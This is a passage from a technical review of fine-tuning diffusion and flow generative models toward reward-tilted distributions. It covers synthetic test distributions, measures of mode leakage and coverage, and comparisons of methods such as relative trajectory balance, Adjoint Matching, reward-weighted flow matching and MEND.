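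The optimum multiplies the reference probability of each output by a factor that depends on its reward, which changes both the weight of each mode and where samples tend to fall within it. The optima for forward KL and other f-divergences, which compare two distributions output by output, do the same with different factors. *WTF?!* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to travel. The resulting objective moves individual samples towards higher reward and does not reweight the reference distribution. Under such a penalty, the probability that leaves an unwanted mode would tend to go to the nearest acceptable region, so one neighbouring mode could receive most of it. In the filtered distribution, A, C and D all grow by the same factor, but this depends on using a penalty that reweights outputs according to their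 reward alone.

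## How suppression and coverage are drawn and measured on synthetic distributions

The target of fine-tuning is the tilted distribution, which nobody can compute for a large image or language model. When such a model loses a wanted mode, it is hard to tell whether the target also lacks that mode or training failed to reach the target. Researchers therefore test fine-tuning methods on small synthetic distributions, usually in one or two dimensions, where they know the reference distribution and can compute the target exactly.

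### Distributions with a known target

The simplest test has one dimension and two modes. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) uses an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. The reward is 1 for positive points and 0 for negative ones. Any method's result can be compared with the ideal probability of the negative mode, which at $\beta=0.2$ is $1/(1+e^5)$, or about 0.0067.

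A ring of Gaussians can test both whether fine-tuning suppresses a mode and whether it gives the other modes the right proportions. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) places eight equally weighted clusters on a circle of radius 2.83, each with standard deviation 0.354. The reward gives cluster $k$, numbered from 0 to 7, a target share of roughly $k/28$, so the first cluster should nearly vanish and the last should hold about a quarter of the probability. A ring also makes it easy to see samples that fall between clusters. In the eight-Gaussian test of *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026), other fine-tuning methods often joined the targets into one continuous ring.

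A square grid lets researchers put unwanted modes right next to wanted ones. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) starts from a grid of 25 equally weighted Gaussians and uses a reward that keeps nine of them, with target shares between 4/61 and 15/61.

Checkerboards have sharp edges, so every sample in an empty square is an error. Dandapanthula and Boffi's board has 18 filled squares, with a smooth bump of reward near the middle. They sample the exact target, the tilted distribution, by drawing points from the filled squares and keeping each with probability $\exp((r-1)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the point's reward and 1 is the highest possible reward.

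On a discrete grid, the target is a table of numbers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses an $n$-dimensional grid where an agent moves one cell at a time and collects a reward where it stops. The highest rewards lie in $2^n$ symmetric regions. The target in this paper is proportional to the reward, so it is not a tilted distribution, but the comparison works the same way.

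A two-dimensional test may be too easy. Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025), in *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, recommend raising the dimension and the distance between modes step by step until a method fails. Their test has two elongated Gaussians with weights 2/3 and 1/3. They designed it for algorithms that sample from a known density, but their argument also applies to fine-tuning. A method that fails on two known modes is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem, but success on two modes is much weaker evidence of how it will perform on one.

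### When a miss is the method's fault

An imperfect reference model can also cause a gap between the tuned model and the exact target. Dandapanthula and Boffi trained a network to generate the checkerboard, and any error in that network carries over into the tuned samples. For the two-mode mixture they used the exact velocity field, which removes this source of error.

The other cause is a mismatch between the target and the objective. Venkatraman and colleagues define their target as the reference density multiplied by a function $r(x)$, but the printed objective for their reinforcement-learning baseline uses $r$ itself as the reward, with a KL weight $\alpha$. The optimum of that objective is the reference density times $\exp(r/\alpha)$, which differs from the target. If their code follows the printed formula, part of the baseline's error comes from the choice of objective and would remain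 even with perfect training.

### Reading the plots

A scatter plot has one dot per sample. It is good for spotting a missing cluster, a shifted cluster or stray samples between clusters, but poor for judging proportions. If a mode falls from 20% to 10% in a plot of 2,000 samples, its cloud has about 200 dots instead of 400. The two clouds look almost the same because the dots near the centre overlap in both, and the outermost dot typically lies 3.3 standard deviations from the centre instead of 3.5.

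Density plots use colour to show the probability density at each point. On a linear colour scale, a mode whose peak is 0.5% as high as the tallest one looks like background, so a logarithmic scale is better for showing leakage. Researchers often estimate the density by smoothing samples, and too much smoothing fills the gaps between modes.

Trajectory plots follow individual samples from noise to the finished output, or an agent across a plane. They can show when a sample settles into a mode. The order in which samples separate matters in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, where the four clusters are 8 units apart horizontally but only 4 vertically, so samples split into left and right before they split into top and bottom. With one setting of the method, the tuned model collapsed within each vertical pair but kept both the left and right sides. The weakness of trajectory plots is that only a few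 paths fit in one picture. If a model has 1% leakage, a plot of 50 paths has a 60% chance of containing no unwanted path.

A histogram with one bar per mode makes the proportions easy to read but doesn't show how samples are distributed within or between modes. Assigning each sample to its nearest centre gives eight equal bars for both a continuous ring and eight separate clusters. Counting only samples within a set distance of a centre helps if that distance is small enough. In the geometry of Lee, Kang and colleagues, neighbouring centres are about six standard deviations apart, so 96% of a thin, even ring lies within three standard deviations of some centre. Within two standard deviations, the share is 64% for the ring and 86% for true Gaussian clusters.

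### Leakage and mode shares

To measure a mode's probability, one divides the output space into one region per mode. Grenioux and colleagues assign each point to whichever Gaussian has the higher density there, then calculate the share of samples in each region. They prefer these shares to more general distances because the shares take little compute and are easy to interpret.

Let $q_k$ be the tuned model's probability for mode $k$. Leakage $\ell$ is the sum of $q_k$ over the unwanted modes. For a wanted mode, let $s_k=q_k/(1-\ell)$ be its share of the wanted probability, and let $t_k$ be the same share in the exact target. Dividing by $1-\ell$ keeps leakage from affecting the coverage measures.

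The number of modes covered depends on a threshold. If one sample is enough, a mode that has lost 98% of its probability can still count as covered. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* (2026) instead defines uniform coverage as every mode having at least a fraction $c$ of its target mass. For the wanted shares, this means $s_k\ge c\,t_k$.

Presence and proportion can come apart. According to *General-purpose post-sampling reweighting method for multimodal target measures* (2026), simulations often end with many modes sampled well locally but with the wrong relative weights. Total variation distance measures errors in the weights:

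$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_k|s_k-t_k|.$$

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. It equals the amount of probability one would have to move between modes to match the target. The L1 distance is the same sum without the factor of one half, so it runs from 0 to 2. Published values may use another scale. Sinha and colleagues report an L1 distance of only 0.028 for a model that put most of its probability on one of four equally good modes. The full L1 distance for such a model must exceed 0.5, so they apparently averaged over the grid cells. Such averages shrink as the grid grows, so they are not comparable between grids of different sizes.

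Entropy over the wanted modes, $H=-\sum_k s_k\ln s_k$, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across them. It should equal the target's entropy, which need not be the maximum. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related score, entropic mode coverage, which is meant to be 0 for a model stuck in one mode and 1 for one that visits all modes equally. But the printed formula averages the entropy of each sample's mode assignment, so the score is 0 whenever each sample clearly belongs to a single mode, however many modes the model visits. Averaging the assignments first and then taking the entropy gives the intended score.

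The table uses these measures, with $c = 1/2$, to compare each of two possible tuned models from the four-mode example with the filtered distribution. The models' probabilities for A, B, C and D are (0.60, 0.01, 0.30, 0.09) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005).

| Measure | Filtered distribution | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wanted modes covered | 3 | 3 | 1 |
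| Total variation over wanted modes | 0 | 0.052 | 0.418 |
| Entropy over wanted modes (nats) | 0.956 | 0.883 | 0.063 |

Giving A, C and D a probability of one third each would raise the entropy to 1.099, but the total variation distance from the filtered distribution would be 0.238.

### Distances between sets of samples

Some measures compare two sets of samples without dividing the space into modes. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that samples must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

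$$W_1(q,p)=\min\ \mathbb{E}\|x-y\|,$$

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing samples $x$ from $q$ with samples $y$ from $p$. Moving a lost mode's 5% of probability to a neighbour 6 units away costs 0.3. Shifting every sample by 0.3 units costs the same, so the number alone cannot distinguish a lost mode from a slight displacement.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones:

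$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x,x'$ come from one distribution and $y,y'$ from the other. If the kernel is wide enough to span a mode but not the gaps, the result is roughly $\sum_k(q_k-p_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the target probability of mode $k$. Losing a mode with a probability of 0.01 then contributes only about 0.0001.

Blessing and colleagues warn that the choice of kernel or cost function can bias a comparison. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that all the measures it tested could distinguish a collapsed distribution from a full one, but under different conditions. MMD needs a suitable kernel, while the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares one-dimensional projections, needs projections that separate the modes.

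Dandapanthula and Boffi report the mean reward and the covariance trace, which is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. On their checkerboard, the exact target had a trace of 0.457, while samples from the simplest guidance method had a trace of 1.930 and were far too spread out. The trace works less well as a measure of coverage, because eight equal clusters on a ring have the same trace as two opposite clusters with half the probability each.

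Any single distance also combines sample quality and mode coverage in one number. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) gives this as the reason evaluators of generative models now use pairs of measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated samples that resemble real data, and recall is the share of real data that the model can reproduce.

Blessing and colleagues explain that averages over the model's own samples are particularly poor at detecting lost modes, because no sample comes from a mode the model has dropped. They recommend adding measures that average over the target's samples, such as the forward KL divergence. The reverse divergence changes little when a rare mode disappears, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. For the second model's wanted shares, it would rise only from 0.507 to 0.560 if C and D vanished.

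### Splitting the KL divergence

Developers often track the reverse KL divergence from the reference model during training. A large value may reflect successful suppression, damage to the wanted modes, or both. The earlier formula for complete removal separates these two effects and extends to a model with some leakage.

Let $w$ be the unwanted mode's probability under the reference model and $\ell$ its probability under the tuned model $\pi$. Write $\pi_W$ for the tuned model's distribution over wanted outputs alone, rescaled to sum to one, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref},W}$ for the reference model's. For every wanted output, $\pi(x)=(1-\ell)\,\pi_W(x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)=(1-w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},W}(x)$, so

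$$\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}=\log\frac{1-\ell}{1-w}+\log\frac{\pi_W(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},W}(x)}.$$

Unwanted outputs split in the same way, with $\ell$ and $w$ in place of $1-\ell$ and $1-w$. Averaging over the tuned model's samples gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{\ell\ln\frac{\ell}{w}+(1-\ell)\ln\frac{1-\ell}{1-w}}_{\text{cost of suppression}}+\underbrace{(1-\ell)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_W\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref},W})}_{\text{change within the wanted modes}}$$

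plus $\ell$ times the divergence inside the unwanted mode. That last term is zero when each mode is a single outcome and usually negligible when leakage is small. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, use the same split for correct and incorrect answers from language models.

The two models in the table have the same leakage, so suppression costs both of them 0.309 nats:

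$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.30}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.70}\approx0.309.$$

The change within the wanted modes is 0.012 nats for the first model and 0.502 for the second, which brings the totals to 0.321 and 0.811. The total alone would be ambiguous, because completely removing an unwanted mode with a reference probability of 0.556 also gives a total of about 0.81 nats, even if the wanted modes keep their exact proportions.

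If the reward deliberately changes the proportions of the wanted modes, the second part should not be zero. In the test by Venkatraman and colleagues, removing 16 of the 25 modes contributes $\ln(25/9)\approx1.022$ nats, and giving the other nine their unequal target shares adds a second part of 0.135 nats.

Entropy splits in a similar way, and Huang and colleagues conclude that total entropies are comparable only between models with similar accuracy. In the four-mode example, filtering out B lowers the total entropy from 1.280 to 0.956 nats, even though A, C and D keep their relative proportions.

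### How many samples are enough

A measured share $\hat p$ from $n$ independent samples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With 1,000 wanted samples, D's target share of 0.143 has a standard error of 0.011. Even a model that matched the target exactly would show a total variation of about 0.016 on average, so the first model's 0.052 is more than sampling noise.

The standard-error formula fails when there are no unwanted outputs, because it gives an uncertainty of zero. Dandapanthula and Boffi, for example, report a success rate of 1.000 ± 0.000 from 1,000 trials. A better method is to find the largest leakage rate $\ell$ that would still have a 5% chance of producing no unwanted outputs in $n$ samples. Setting $(1-\ell)^n=0.05$ gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 0.003 for 1,000 trials. If 30,000 samples contain no unwanted outputs, the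 upper bound is about 0.0001.

The ideal leakage in the four-mode example at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.00002, one fifth of that bound. Measuring it to within 10% by counting would take about five million samples. On a small discrete grid, one can compute the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling.

Low variation across repeated runs does not show that a method is accurate. Grenioux and colleagues repeat each estimate 48 times with 8,192 samples. For a mode with a probability of 2/3, independent sampling should make the estimates vary by about 0.005. Several methods showed no variation at all because every run had collapsed in the same way.

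### A test protocol

A fair test begins with checking the reference model's mode shares and computing the exact optimum of the objective. Plots of the reference, the target and the tuned model should have the same axes, colour scale and number of samples. The target plot is essential because a distribution that looks collapsed may be correct, as with the four clusters in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* at $\beta=1$.

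Leakage and coverage belong in separate columns. Reporting leakage as the number of hits and the number of samples lets readers calculate the uncertainty. For coverage, the full list of wanted shares is best when there are few modes. When there are many, total variation and the lowest ratio $s_k/t_k$ summarise it well. The share of samples outside all modes reveals failures such as the continuous ring. A new measure should also give correct results on models with known coverage. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* trained separate policies on demonstrations with one, two and four goals, and its mutual-information score was correctly 0.00 for the one-goal policy.

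A method needs testing at several values of $\beta$, since it may look good at one value only because that setting suits the test. Testing a range can also locate the smallest $\beta$ that preserves coverage. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) measures this boundary for models of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, with a reward that favours one mode. The boundary was 0.224 when the modes overlapped in the model's internal representation and 0.00316, about 71 times lower, when a different design kept them further apart. The overlap did no harm before fine-tuning, so a test of the reference model alone would have missed the problem.

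Finally, experimenters should repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and show the results for each seed. If three runs collapse onto A, C and D, their average gives each mode a third of the probability and looks like good coverage. Experimenters should also fix the stopping rule for training in advance. Lee, Kang and colleagues select the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence to the exact target, which shows the best a method can do, but a developer working with a real model has no exact target to compare checkpoints against.

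## How closely training algorithms reach the target

Venkatraman and colleagues found that, on the grid of 25 Gaussians, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed a target that their own method reproduced almost exactly. Other groups have since used the same test. According to a later re-examination, much of the original gap came from the objective, not the training algorithm.

### The 25-Gaussian test

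The 25 centres form a square grid with a spacing of 5, and each Gaussian has unit variance. The reference model is a diffusion model trained on samples from this mixture. The nine modes that the reward function $r(x)$ keeps have weights of 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 15 out of 61. The target distribution is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,r(x)$. Each method fine-tuned the reference model toward this target for 5,000 updates, with batches of 500 samples.

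The baseline was REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$. Venkatraman and colleagues show results for $\alpha$ at 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. High values kept the model close to the reference. A value of 0.5 came closest to the target, though the density plot still differed visibly from it. Below 0.3, training tended to collapse onto single modes, as it did with no penalty.

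### Relative trajectory balance

The method that did better, relative trajectory balance (RTB), works on whole sampling paths $x_0\to x_1\to\dots\to x_T$, from noise to finished sample. The probability of one path is easy to compute, because it is a product of Gaussian step probabilities. The probability of the output is not, because many paths lead to the same output. RTB therefore asks for a condition on every path:

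$$Z\,p_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_T)=r(x_T)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0,\dots,x_T).$$

Adding up both sides over all paths that end at the same output gives $Z\,p_\theta(x_T)=r(x_T)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T)$, which is the target.

To turn the condition into a loss, one takes logarithms and squares the difference. When both models draw $x_0$ from the same noise distribution, the loss for one path is

$$\Big(\log Z-\log r(x_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}\Big)^2.$$

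A training step generates a batch of paths, computes the sum for each, and adjusts the network and the learned number $\log Z$ to bring the bracket closer to zero. The update raises a path's probability if the bracket is negative, which means the tuned model generates that path too rarely, and lowers the probability if the bracket is positive.

The paths need not come from the current model, so RTB can learn from modes the model no longer samples. Venkatraman and colleagues added extra noise to the sampler early in training and later reduced it to zero, which brought RTB closer to the target. The same noise did not help their REINFORCE baseline, which assumes on-policy samples.

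### Checking the comparison

The baseline's printed objective has its optimum at $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\alpha)$, which does not equal $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,r$ for any value of $\alpha$. If the reward in each kept mode is proportional to its weight and $\alpha$ makes the modes of weight 10 exactly twice as probable as those of weight 5, then the mode of weight 15 is four times as probable as those of weight 5, rather than three times as in the target. The 16 unwanted modes, which have a reward of zero, would together keep 37% of the probability.

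The formula in the appendix may not match the code, and it also adds the KL term where it should subtract it. But Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) revisited the experiment in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* and found the same kind of fault. The rewards along a path must add up to $\log r$ of the output to give the intended target. The original rewards did not, so the baseline was training toward a different distribution. With the reward corrected, REINFORCE with a KL penalty recovered the nine modes as accurately as RTB. The corrected baseline also learned from off-policy samples, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

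Deleu and colleagues also proved that the RTB loss equals the Trust-PCL loss up to a factor of $\alpha^2$. Trust-PCL is a KL-regularised reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2018, so RTB's success is not evidence against KL-regularised reinforcement learning in general. They expect RTB to have a clearer advantage over plain REINFORCE on harder tasks.

The sweep of $\alpha$ also needs reinterpreting, because tuning $\alpha$ until the plot looks right changes the optimum as well as the strength of the penalty. With the correct reward $\log r$, the optimum is $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,r^{1/\alpha}$, which is the target only at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.5$ every weight is squared, and the share of the heaviest mode rises from 0.246 to 0.417.

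### The bias from the starting noise

A correct reward does not guarantee that a diffusion or flow model reaches the tilted distribution, because the KL penalty usually compares sampling paths rather than outputs. The path divergence is easy to compute as a sum over steps, and it is never smaller than the divergence between outputs. Penalising the path divergence would still give the tilted distribution if training could also change the distribution of the starting noise, but in practice the starting noise stays a standard Gaussian.

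Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, showed what follows. With the distribution of $x_0$ fixed, the best the model can do is to tilt the paths from each starting noise separately:

$$p^*(\text{path}\mid x_0)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{path}\mid x_0)\,\exp(R(x_T)/\beta)}{Z(x_0)},\qquad Z(x_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(R(x_T)/\beta)\mid x_0\big].$$

The tilted distribution has one normalising constant for all outputs, but here each starting noise has its own, as each prompt does in a language model. Probability removed from an unwanted mode can therefore move only to outputs that the same starting noise could already produce.

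In the four-mode example, suppose that half of the starting noises lead to A or D and the other half to B or C. An unlimited penalty on B then has the following effect.

| | A | B (unwanted) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the noises, before and after | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second half, before | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second half, after | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All noises, after | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
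| Filtered distribution | 0.571 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

C receives all of B's probability and becomes the most common output. The ratio of A to C to D changes from 4 : 2 : 1 to 4 : 5 : 1, although all three have the same reward. Changing $\beta$ would not restore the original ratio, and measuring only leakage would not reveal the change.

The bias grows with the influence of the starting noise. In a flow model that adds no randomness, each starting noise leads to exactly one output. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that fine-tuning with this penalty then has no effect, so a starting noise that led to B before fine-tuning still leads to B afterward.

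Relative trajectory balance (RTB) also cannot always reach the target exactly when the starting distribution is fixed. Summing its condition over all paths from one starting noise $x_0$ gives $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r(x_T)\mid x_0]$. Because $Z$ is a constant, a model can satisfy the condition exactly only if the average of $r$ under the reference model is the same for every starting noise.

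### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by making the sampler's output independent of its starting noise. A trained flow or diffusion model can generate samples with any amount of fresh randomness $\sigma(t)$ at each time, as long as the drift, the non-random part of the movement, compensates for it. The choice of $\sigma(t)$ then affects how strongly the output depends on the starting noise, but not the distribution at any time.

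They proved that exactly one schedule makes the two independent. For a flow that mixes noise and data in a straight line, with $t=0$ for pure noise and $t=1$ for data, it is

$$\sigma(t)^2=\frac{2(1-t)}{t}.$$

This is 2 at the halfway point, 198 at $t=0.01$, and infinite at the start. Near the start, the sampler approximately follows $dx=-\tfrac{x}{t}\,dt+\sqrt{2/t}\,dB$, where $dB$ is fresh random noise. Between times $\varepsilon$ and $t$, the influence of the initial position shrinks by a factor of about $\varepsilon/t$, which goes to zero if the sampler starts at exactly $\varepsilon=0$.

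Every starting noise in the four-mode example would then lead to A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so tilting the distribution from each starting noise separately gives the same result as tilting the whole distribution. The schedule is needed only during fine-tuning. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), it is the only training schedule that lets developers sample the tuned model with any other schedule, including the usual one without added noise.

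The Adjoint Matching algorithm samples a path with the current model and calculates how a small change at each step would alter the final reward. It then trains the network, by ordinary least squares, to push each step in the direction that increases the reward. This requires the gradient of the reward, which is zero almost everywhere for a classifier that returns only 0 or 1. A penalty on an unwanted mode would therefore need a smooth score, which would have the side effects on wanted modes described earlier.

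A computer cannot add infinite noise, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports that developers have to cap the noise near the start and take smaller steps there. Very large early noise can also focus training too heavily on nearly shapeless samples and weaken the reward signal. Capping the noise brings back some of the bias. By the estimate above, a sampler that starts at $t=0.01$ still retains about a tenth of its starting position at $t=0.1$.

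### Collapse under repeated reweighting

Another family of methods avoids path penalties by reweighting samples. The current model generates a batch, each sample receives a weight $w(x)$ that increases with its reward, and the network trains on the weighted batch as if it were new data. Under perfect learning, one round multiplies the model's density by $w$. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, proved what happens when the model keeps training on its own output. After $N$ rounds the distribution is proportional to

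$$w(x)^N\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x).$$

If a single output has the highest reward, the distribution shrinks towards that point as $N$ grows.

With the common choice $w(x)=\exp(\tau R(x))$, $N$ rounds produce the tilted distribution with $\beta=1/(\tau N)$, so each further round acts like lowering $\beta$. In the four-mode example with $\tau=1$, ten rounds correspond to $\beta=0.1$ and fifty to $\beta=0.02$. With the earlier bonus of 0.1 for D, the probability of D rises from 0.312 after ten rounds to 0.961 after fifty. A developer who sees B disappear and keeps training would lose most of the probability on A and C without changing any setting.

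In practice, a wanted mode can lose share even when it is exactly tied with the others. Each round learns from a finite batch, so a mode that happens to be under-represented in one round starts the next with a lower share, and the weights do not correct the loss.

The simplest remedy is to fix the total amount of reweighting in advance. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that fill in masked tokens in any order. It multiplies the distribution by $\exp(hR)$ at each stage, with a small $h$, and stops when the values of $h$ add up to a chosen total $A$. The end point is the tilted distribution with $\beta=1/A$. A single stage has the same target, but a few samples can then carry nearly all the weight, and Chen and colleagues warn that this also causes mode collapse. The problem is worse when the unwanted mode is more probable. Removing B in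 one stage leaves 70% of the samples usable, while removing a mode with a probability of 0.999 leaves one in a thousand.

### A penalty on the change in velocity

Fan and colleagues chose instead to restrain the rounds with a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance. Computing that distance for a flow model is impractical, but they proved an upper bound:

$$W_2^2(p_\theta,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\le e^{2L}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,t)\|^2\,dt,$$

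where $L$ limits how quickly the velocity can change from one point to the next. The full method, ORW-CFM-W2, adds the squared velocity difference to the weighted training loss, with a weight $\lambda$. In their analysis, each round still multiplies the density by $w$, but also by a factor that shrinks wherever the model's velocity has departed from the reference. The pull towards high reward and the pull back can then balance.

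Fan and colleagues tested suppression on a small model of handwritten digits. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd, so the odd digits were the unwanted modes. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the model collapsed to almost identical images. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.8 restored variety with little loss of reward. The sample images and reward curves they report are enough to establish the collapse, but not to determine whether 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kept their original proportions.

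Training may not reach the target distribution, because the loss at each point is smallest when the velocity is a weighted average of the reward-weighted velocity and the reference velocity. Averaging velocities is different from averaging or reweighting distributions, and it does not guarantee any particular ratio between modes. Where nearly all paths lead to unwanted outputs, the reward weights are also small, so the average stays close to the reference velocity and may still lead samples to those outputs.

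Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026), in *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, use the same kind of average on purpose. Their method learns from samples of the desired distribution and needs no reward. At regularisation strength $\beta$, its optimal velocity is

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,v_{\mathrm{target}}+\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,v_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

and training lowers $\beta$ gradually to zero. The average matters only along the way, since the end point is the target itself.

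One experiment compared four methods in two dimensions, starting from a reference model with one Gaussian and aiming for a target with two. The table gives the share of samples within a fixed radius of each target centre.

| Method | Upper mode | Lower mode | Elsewhere | Time per epoch (pretraining = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continued training | 0.446 | 0.394 | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| Gradual Fine-Tuning | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.166 | 1.6 |
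| Adjoint Matching | 0.390 | 0.228 | 0.382 | 26.1 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 0.042 | 0.000 | 0.958 | 3.7 |

The two methods trained on target samples clearly did better, and ordinary continued training did about as well as the gradual version. But this task is close to the opposite of mode suppression, because the model has to gain a mode. If a method trains on the model's own samples, those samples may never include the new region. Suppression only requires moving probability between regions that the reference model already reaches. A developer could also use the methods trained on target samples for suppression, by drawing samples from the reference model, discarding every B and training on the rest.

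### Generators with few steps

Some newer generators produce a sample in one step or a handful, which gives methods that adjust a long sampling path few steps to adjust. Lee, Kang and colleagues designed a method, FAV, that needs only finished samples. It moves each sample in a batch towards regions where the reference model's samples are dense, up the gradient of the reward, and away from the other samples. This repulsion between samples keeps the batch from gathering at one point. The network then learns to output the moved samples directly.

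On the ring of eight Gaussians, where the target nearly removes one cluster, FAV had the lowest KL divergence from the target for generators with 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Both baselines, Adjoint Matching and REINFORCE with a KL penalty, got markedly worse as the number of steps fell, and neither applies directly to one-step generators.

The starting-noise bias may explain part of REINFORCE's gap. Lee, Kang and colleagues chose REINFORCE's noise level by a search, which gave 0.01 for two steps and 0.20 for sixteen. On the same scale, the memoryless schedule has a level of $\sqrt2$, about 141 times the first value and 7 times the second. The sampler therefore still depended strongly on its starting noise, and even perfect training would have missed the target. Both baselines also had to use the generator's average velocity over a long step in place of its velocity at a single moment, an approximation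 that is worst when there are few steps. FAV's lead shows that it suits these generators, but is weaker evidence of how the methods would compare on an ordinary flow model.

### Moving samples a short way

*MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) moves samples instead of reweighting them. For each prompt, it generates a group of samples and caps the reward at the group's 75th percentile, so samples that already score well stay where they are. For the others, it tries a few moves up the reward gradient and accepts a move only if the gain in capped reward exceeds the squared distance divided by $2\tau$. A larger $\tau$ therefore allows longer moves for the same gain. The network then learns to reproduce the accepted moves.

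A one-dimensional test of MEND uses three Gaussians, centred at 2.2, 0 and −2.2. The true reward peaks at 0.85 for the first and at 1 for the other two. The learned reward used in training wrongly keeps rising beyond the outer modes, where there is no data. One round of MEND barely changed the modes' probabilities, from 0.217, 0.430 and 0.350 to 0.218, 0.430 and 0.353. Plain gradient ascent on the learned reward moved 0.127 of the probability into the region without data.

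Saini and colleagues contrast MEND, which keeps the first mode, with reweighting at $\beta=0.05$, which nearly loses it even under the true reward. The optimal distribution for reweighting has the same loss, because a reward gap of 0.15 lowers the first peak relative to the other by a factor of $e^{0.15/0.05}=e^3$, or about 20. MEND avoids this loss because it is designed for a different aim.

For the same reason, MEND is poorly suited to removing a mode. With the example's $\tau$ of 0.25, a sample that could gain a full unit of reward can move at most 0.6, the longest step the method tries, while the modes are 2.2 apart. Emptying an unwanted mode would take many rounds, and would work only if the reward rose all the way across the gap. MEND's near-perfect coverage was measured in a test with no mode to suppress.

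MEND also eventually fails when the reward is wrong. Over the first 15 rounds, it preserved every mode's probability and placed at most 0.0003 of the total probability outside the data, compared with 0.16 for gradient ascent. From round 16, moves into the empty region began to pass the check based on the learned reward, and by round 18 MEND had drifted further than gradient ascent. Saini and colleagues conclude that the cap only postpones the failure, because the check uses the same faulty reward as the training.

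A KL penalty would not fix this example either. Outside the data, the learned reward rises by 4.5 per unit of distance. By the earlier formula for a Gaussian with a linear reward, tilting at $\beta=0.05$ would move the mode at 2.2 about 10 units outwards. Limiting the shift to one standard deviation requires a $\beta$ of about 1.5, but at that value the genuine differences in reward barely affect the tilted distribution.

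### Modes that overlap inside the model

In all these examples, the modes are well separated in the space where the model works. But many image generators run diffusion in a compressed space learned by an encoder network. The encoder's usual training pulls its outputs towards a single standard Gaussian and penalizes tight, distant clusters more than broad ones, so modes that are distinct in the data can overlap in the compressed space.

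Wang's *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* links this overlap to the gap in $\beta$ reported earlier for alanine dipeptide. With the usual Gaussian design, the smallest $\beta$ that preserved coverage was 0.224, and the smallest distance between modes was 0.81 times their width. Giving each mode its own Gaussian lowered that $\beta$ to 0.00316 and raised the distance to 1.03 times the width.

The target distribution does not explain the difference between the two designs. Wang calculated the boundary for the exact target, which was about 0.000024 for the usual design and 0.000035 for the other. If training had reached the target, the two designs would have behaved much alike, with the usual one slightly ahead. The observed boundaries were thousands of times higher than the calculated ones for the usual design and about 90 times higher for the other. The paper cautions that the calculation is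 unreliable when modes overlap.

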